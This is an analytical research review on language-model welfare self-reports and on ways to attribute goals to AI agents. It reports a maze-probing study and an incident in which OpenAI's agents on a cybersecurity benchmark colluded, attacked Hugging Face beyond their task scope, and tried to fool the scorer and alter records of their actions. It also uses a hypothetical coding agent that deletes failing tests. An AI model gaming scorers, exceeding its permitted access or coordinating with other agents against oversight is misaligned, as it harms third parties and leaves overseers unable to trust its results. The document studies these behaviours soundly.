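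Anthropic raises this objection itself. It says it can train Claude to express, or even hold, particular views about its own welfare, and that the reliability of the model's reports remains highly uncertain. It also notes that Claude's ratings of its own situation became much more positive with Claude Opus 4.5. That was the first model for which a document describing the character and values Anthropic wants in Claude played a large part in training. Anthropic made major changes to how it trained Claude's character at the same time. It does not claim that these changes caused the rise in ratings, but they are an obvious possible cause.

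In 83% of the automated interviews, Mythos Preview objected that its reports might be unreliable because they came from training. When interviewers asked it to elaborate, it usually mentioned that Anthropic has an interest in what it reports, and it often compared itself to a person who has adapted to mistreatment and no longer minds it. These are good reasons for caution, but hearing them from the model adds no independent evidence, because its doubts may also come from training.

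The same question arises about resistance to pressure. Sokol and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 4.7, but they point out that Anthropic's documentation for it describes synthetic training data designed to stop the model from giving in when users push back. If a model with that training refuses to say that the Earth is flat, it may have learned to hold on to its beliefs under pressure, or it may have learned only to disagree in conversations like those in the training data. They suggest testing whether the model also resists when the facts and forms of pressure are ones the training did not cover.

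An attitude can be real even if it comes from training. People acquire many beliefs and preferences through upbringing and schooling, and Sokol and colleagues accept that a belief added late in training could be as central to a model as one it learned earlier. The objection succeeds only if training changed what the model says without changing the attitude it describes. For example, teaching a child to say "I love vegetables" does not necessarily change what the child will eat.

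For language models, researchers could test this by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether the training data includes statements about how the model feels about its situation. They could interview both copies about abusive users, for example, apply the emotion probes, and give each copy a chance to end an abusive conversation. If the copies described their feelings differently but had similar activations and ended conversations equally often, the extra data would have changed mainly their reports. In the manual interviews, Mythos Preview's answers included a request that Anthropic not train it on data that directly describes its self-reports, so that those reports could come from "genuine introspection".

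## What it means for a language model to have a goal

Having a goal means being disposed to bring something about. Interviews show only what a model says it wants, and a model could describe a goal consistently without acting on it, or bring about an outcome it never mentions. This difference matters most for agents that act over many steps, such as coding agents.

### Five senses of "goal"

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to make its payroll program calculate overtime correctly. Each of the program's automated tests checks the pay of one imaginary employee and prints an error message if the amount is wrong. The agent's "goal" could mean any of five things, and all five differ in the case below.

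| Sense | In the payroll task | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed goal | Every employee gets the right overtime pay | The prompt |
| Stated goal | The code is easy to maintain | What the agent says it is trying to do |
| Rewarded outcome | The code passes tests that the agent can't see | The developer's training records |
| Behavioral goal | The code passes the tests that the agent can see | What the agent brings about in a range of circumstances |
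| Represented goal | No error messages appear | The agent's activations, and the effects of altering them |

This agent might write a program that pays the imaginary employees correctly and everyone else wrongly. That would achieve its behavioral goal but not the instructed one. Its behavioral and represented goals are harder to tell apart, because failing tests normally print error messages. If someone turned off the messages and the agent stopped work, an observer would have to revise the description of its behavioral goal as well.

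A model's own goal may differ from the outcome that its training rewarded. Training strengthens whatever behavior earned the rewards, and that behavior could have come from several different goals or from no goal at all. For example, the model that Smith and colleagues describe, which gave wrong answers to anyone called Alice, may have learned only to respond to the name.

The different senses of "goal" can also apply to different things. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that questions about representation are primarily about the language model, while questions about dispositions to act are about the chatbot built on it. A new prompt or tool could therefore change an agent's behavioral goal without changing the model's weights.

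A model can prefer one outcome to another without having the goal of bringing it about. The models that Mazeika and colleagues tested chose between two outcomes at a time, and they very consistently ranked outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot, but answering "A" or "B" does not bring about either outcome. A model's choice between two tasks is better evidence of a desire if the model then has to do the task it picked, and better still if it had to give something up to get that task.

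### One action, two explanations

Suppose the payroll agent deletes a failing test. At least two combinations of belief and goal would explain this:

- It wants overtime pay to be right, and believes that the test is out of date because the law has changed.
- It wants all the tests to pass, and believes that the test is correct but hard to satisfy.

Someone who sees only the deletion can't tell whether the agent has a bad goal or is mistaken about the law. An observer who assumes that the agent knows the law will infer a bad goal, and one who assumes that its goal is good will infer a mistake about the law.

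Giving the agent a copy of the current law, which shows that the test is correct, would help distinguish these goals. An agent that wanted the pay to be right would restore the test and fix the code. An agent that wanted the tests to pass already believed the test was correct, so the document would give it no new reason to restore the test. It might still do so if it took the document as a sign that someone was checking its work, so the researcher should put the document among the files the agent has to read anyway.

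The same problem arises with degrees of belief, because how much an agent will do for an outcome depends on both how likely and how valuable it takes the outcome to be. Suppose two agents will each give up 2 points for a chance at some outcome. One may think the chance is 0.2 and value the outcome at 10 points, while the other thinks the chance is 0.4 and values it at 5. If both care about points, we could distinguish them by offering each a ticket that yields 1 point if the outcome happens. The first should give up at most 0.2 points for the ticket, and the second at most 0.4.

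### Comparing an agent with an ideal one

Behavioral measures start from a candidate goal. Researchers work out which action in each situation would best achieve that goal (the *optimal policy*) and compare the agent's actions with this policy.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses an influential definition of goal-directedness by MacDermott and colleagues. MacDermott and colleagues consider a system directed at a goal to the extent that one can predict its behavior well by assuming it is optimizing for that goal. In their example, a mouse in a maze may or may not be looking for cheese. Its goal-directedness score is lowest if it moves at random and highest if it always takes the single best turn.

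Suppose the mouse comes to ten junctions and turns towards the cheese at nine. The hypothesis that it wants the cheese correctly predicts nine turns, while tossing a coin would predict about five. But if the mouse turned left every time, the hypothesis that it always turns left correctly predicts all ten. The experimenter has to move the cheese to find out which hypothesis is better.

A mouse with a poor sense of smell could want the cheese badly and still score low. Everitt and colleagues therefore measure an agent's abilities first and then ask how fully it uses them. Suppose an agent gets each of two steps right 90% of the time when tested on them separately. It should then succeed about 81% of the time on a task that needs both. If it succeeds only half the time, it may not be trying very hard, or it may be bad at combining the steps. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of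 Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Everitt and colleagues found that this kind of measure differs from plain performance in language models and carries over from one task to another.

An experimenter who can design new environments at will can in principle identify an agent's goal from its behavior, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent sees everything relevant and acts optimally. Bellot and colleagues proved that mismatches between the world and the agent's internal picture of it strictly limit what an observer can infer about its goals. This is a reason to examine the agent's beliefs separately. Arghal and colleagues tried to do so by reading them from the agent's activations.

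### A language model in a maze

Their study, from February 2026, used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, as an agent that had to walk to a goal square on a grid, one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes with no circular paths. The agent received the whole grid as text, so it didn't have to explore or remember anything. The researchers had noticed that even leading models did badly when they could see only part of a grid, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent that fails lacks the goal or the ability to reach it.

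A step counted as correct if it lay on a shortest route. The share of correct steps fell from 97.3% in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in the densest mazes. An agent that wanted to reach the goal but found some grids harder would produce this pattern.

The researchers then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, flipped them along the diagonal, and swapped the start with the goal, all of which kept the difficulty the same. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. The researchers concluded that the agent was responding to the task and not to incidental features of particular grids.

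Another set of grids contained keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. In other grids the key was useless because there was no door. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its incorrect steps were towards the key. A third set offered two equally short routes, one of which passed over a useless key, and the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key, but with about a hundred runs of each kind this difference could easily be chance.

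The researchers conjecture that the model associates keys with progress because keys lead to progress in so many games, and that it doesn't always suppress this association in favor of the instructed goal. But the detours are ambiguous in the same way as the deleted test. The agent may have been drawn to the key itself, or it may have wanted only to reach the goal square and believed that the key would help, since the prompt explained what keys and doors do. If the agent still collected keys after being told that there is no door and that the key does nothing, a mistaken belief would be a much less likely explanation.

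### Reading the agent's map

Arghal and colleagues tested what the agent believed about the grid by training probes to read the contents of each square from the agent's activations just before it began to reason. A small neural network identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On grids where it identified 75.7%, a linear probe identified 39.1%. Accuracy was low for walls, but the probe's best estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were less than two steps off on average, even in the largest grids.

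The researchers then worked out the best steps on the map that the probe had produced. On average, 82.5% of the agent's steps were correct on this map. Of the steps that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the map. The researchers attribute these mistakes to the agent representing the grid imprecisely rather than failing to pursue the goal.

This is the right kind of test for separating beliefs from goals, but the result is hard to interpret. On an open floor, two of the four possible steps usually lead closer to the goal, so many of the agent's mistakes will count as correct steps on an inaccurate map by chance. A fair comparison would use maps with random errors of the same size. The agent's steps also fitted the real grid better than the map. The researchers suggest this is because they reduced a blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several candidate positions,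 the maps accounted for more steps than the real grid did, but allowing more positions also makes any step more likely to count as correct.

Errors in the map may come from the probe rather than the agent, and the researchers' edits to the activations do not settle which. The edits changed the agent's choice of step only when they were made to every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the answer. Editing a single layer at the kind of position where the probes read the map had no effect. So there is little evidence yet that the agent uses the map the probe recovers, and such use is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for calling an internal state a belief.

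The activations also carried some information about the agent's plans. A separate decoder predicted the agent's next ten steps all at once, so that it couldn't use its early guesses to work out the later ones. It got the first step right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the agent reasoned, and 66.5% of the time using activations from afterwards. But for sequences of five or more steps, it did better with the activations from before the reasoning, getting the first five steps right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because consecutive steps are often in the same direction. Still, the pattern suggests that the agent began with a rough plan and that reasoning shifted its activations towards the next step.

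### Objections to the measures

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, whether it is based on a system's behavior or its internals. In their view, a high score shows only that the system fits the model the observer chose to describe it with.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections to behavioral measures are about unusual cases. In a maze with no cheese, all routes are equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random is behaving optimally. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives this mouse a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is also the highest score available in that maze, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. They are right, but a situation where nothing the agent does could matter is a bad test of what it wants, and the experimenter can fix this by putting some cheese in the maze.

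Behavioral measures of goals are even harder to apply when agents interact. If two mice are competing for cheese, one that walks away from it may have lost the scent or may be bluffing. Finding the optimal policy requires working out what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A defender of behavioral measures can keep the underlying idea without calculating the optimal policy, because an interpretationist needs only a hypothesis that predicts better than its rivals. People, for example, predict bluffs without calculating the best possible bluff.

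Rajcic and Søgaard raise a more general objection about *granularity*. One can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and the behavior observed so far may fit both the shorter and the longer description. For example, the mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. It is also unclear whether cheese it could eat only tomorrow, or a legal right to the cheese, would satisfy it.

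Internal measures do not require researchers to define the goal in advance. Xu and Rivera, for example, trained classifiers on the activations of systems trained with different kinds of reward, and hoped the classifiers would learn to recognize goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard object that the same goal may take very different forms in different systems, and even within one system. To demonstrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier trained to identify a network's task from its weights did no better than chance.

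The experiment is less damaging than it looks, because it shows only that this classifier could not read a shared code from the raw weights of separately trained networks. A probe normally reads the activations of the one network it was trained on, as in the maze study. Researchers could also have identified each network's task by running it on a few examples. A single model might still represent the same goal differently in different situations. Researchers have to test for this in each case, as they do when they check whether a truth probe trained on statements about cities works on statements about plants.

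Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the agent. A mouse that has learned to find cheese might represent only something yellow. El-Gaby and colleagues found brain cells in mice that track progress through a task, which Rajcic and Søgaard take as evidence that an animal can reach a goal without representing it. If so, a researcher who searches a network for a representation of the final outcome could find none, even in an agent that reliably brings that outcome about. This is a good reason not to treat the represented goal as the only real one. Probes would still be useful, because finding that the mouse represents "something yellow" would tell the experimenter which objects to test in the maze next.

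They recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations without assuming that goals produce the behavior. They admit that people may later use agents in ways the simulations didn't cover. They are also open to the reply that measures of goals are useful in the right settings, as long as researchers state their assumptions. The disagreement is therefore fairly narrow. Observers choose which candidate goals to consider and how finely to describe them, but they don't determine whether the mouse follows the cheese when someone moves the cheese.

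### When two descriptions name the same goal

Accounts of the content of beliefs can also help settle when two descriptions name the same goal. On the possible-worlds account, they do if no possible situation would satisfy one description without satisfying the other. "Every test passes" and "no test fails" therefore name the same goal, assuming that every test either passes or fails. No observation of an agent's success could distinguish them, so a researcher comparing the goals attributed to two agents should count them as one. "Every test passes" and "everyone's pay is right" are different goals, even if they have coincided in every case so far, because one could be achieved without the other.

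Where two goals differ, the researcher can look for a situation that would satisfy only one of them. The table shows what the payroll agent should do in three such situations for each of three possible goals, assuming it knows about the change.

| Change | Wants correct pay | Wants the visible tests to pass | Wants no error messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test expects the wrong amount | Reports or corrects the test | Makes the code produce the wrong amount | Makes the code produce the wrong amount |
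| Someone switches off the error messages | Keeps working | Keeps working | Stops |
| The company hires someone whose case no test covers | Checks that person's pay | Does nothing | Does nothing |

A researcher who used only the faulty test could not tell which of the last two goals the agent has. The agent's behavior also depends on what it knows. An agent that wants correct pay but doesn't notice that the test is faulty would behave like one that wants the tests to pass.

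Sometimes no change of circumstances will help. In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, an astronaut thinks that she is flying to the Evening Star, and an astronomer explains that her destination is Venus. The Evening Star is Venus, so she can't reach one without the other. But if she didn't know this, she might accept a flight to the Evening Star and turn down a flight to Venus, as Pierre might with Londres and London. In this case, changing her information helps. If she accepts both flights once she learns that they go to the same planet, she had one destination all along and two ways of thinking about it.

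Researchers can also test whether an agent wants something for its own sake or only as a means. An agent that wants a key only to open a door should ignore the key when the door is gone. GPT-OSS-20B ignored the key in 83% of such runs, so it mostly treated the key as a means.

A researcher doesn't have to try every possible change. The company needs to know whether its agent aims for correct pay or only for passing the tests, because the difference could cost its employees money. It doesn't need to know whether correct pay in another currency would satisfy the agent's goal equally well. So granularity prevents a complete description of an agent's goal, but researchers can still answer the questions that prompted the investigation.

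### What OpenAI's agents were after

In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the agent must use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

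OpenAI let outside investigators from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected to find the agents trying to steal the answers to their tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) instead concludes that most of the agents seem to have wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

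The best evidence for this is that within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't simply submit the flags, because a research paper about ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete that way. METR understands that OpenAI had not turned on any such check, so the agents could have gotten perfect scores by submitting the flags.

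An observer who assumed that the agents knew how the scorer worked would have struggled to explain the attack. Agents with that knowledge would have had no use for more answers or for information about the scorer, so the observer might have concluded that they wanted to break into Hugging Face for its own sake. Once the observer knows that the agents had a false belief about how the scorer worked, the attack fits the much more ordinary goal of getting a passing score.

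METR also had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and label the reasons they gave, allowing several per agent. By its labels, 97 agents cited information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 cited finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%.

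These numbers are weaker evidence than the fact that the agents had the answers. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it misled them. The two main categories also overlap, because an agent could have wanted to see other agents' transcripts to learn how the scorer had treated them. The reasons come from the agents' reasoning text, which may not reflect what produced the behavior. There is some support for trusting the reasoning text, because the agents seem not to have written it for the scorer. They were very interested in altering the record of their actions but apparently not their reasoning.

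It is clearer that the agents understood their instructions. Many wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and one gave its reasons for going ahead as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". So misunderstanding the goal they were given does not explain what they did. They also did not pursue a passing score by every available means. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first gave it up.

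A reader who commented on Cotra's post suggests a simpler explanation, that the agents were just trying very hard to complete the task. The commenter doesn't distinguish between the instructed goal and the behavioral goal, which is the distinction that matters most here. The explanation is compatible with METR's judgment if completing the task means getting a passing score, since learning about the scorer would then be a means to that end. It is wrong if completing the task means following the instructions, because they required the specified flaw and the agents were looking for ways around that requirement.

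Alternatively, many agents may have wanted the whole group to succeed, not just themselves. Some risked their own tasks on experiments so that others could learn about the scorer, but many of these agents believed that seeing the flag had already spoiled their chances, so they thought they had little to lose. One agent that had proposed a kind of risky experiment decided not to run its own version because the danger to its task was too great. Still, agents freely shared discoveries when doing so didn't help their own score, and METR saw no sign of agents leaving the work to others. Agents may have wanted both to pass and to help each other, with the balance varying from one agent to another.

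Some agents may just have been doing what other agents told them to do. In 25 of the 100 transcripts, the labels indicate a direct assignment from another agent or a division of labor, and a researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. METR did not investigate whether this explains their behavior. It also reports that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and only hoped to find something interesting. Saying that those agents "wanted to understand the scorer" may attribute a more definite goal to them than they had.

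Experiments in a simulated environment could separate several of these readings. Researchers could convince some agents that the scorer checks only the flag. Agents that wanted a passing score would submit the flag and stop, while agents that wanted the group to succeed would first tell the others. Researchers could also test for obedience by having another agent assign work that would help nobody. METR could not run such tests on the internal model because OpenAI had shut it down, even for its own researchers.
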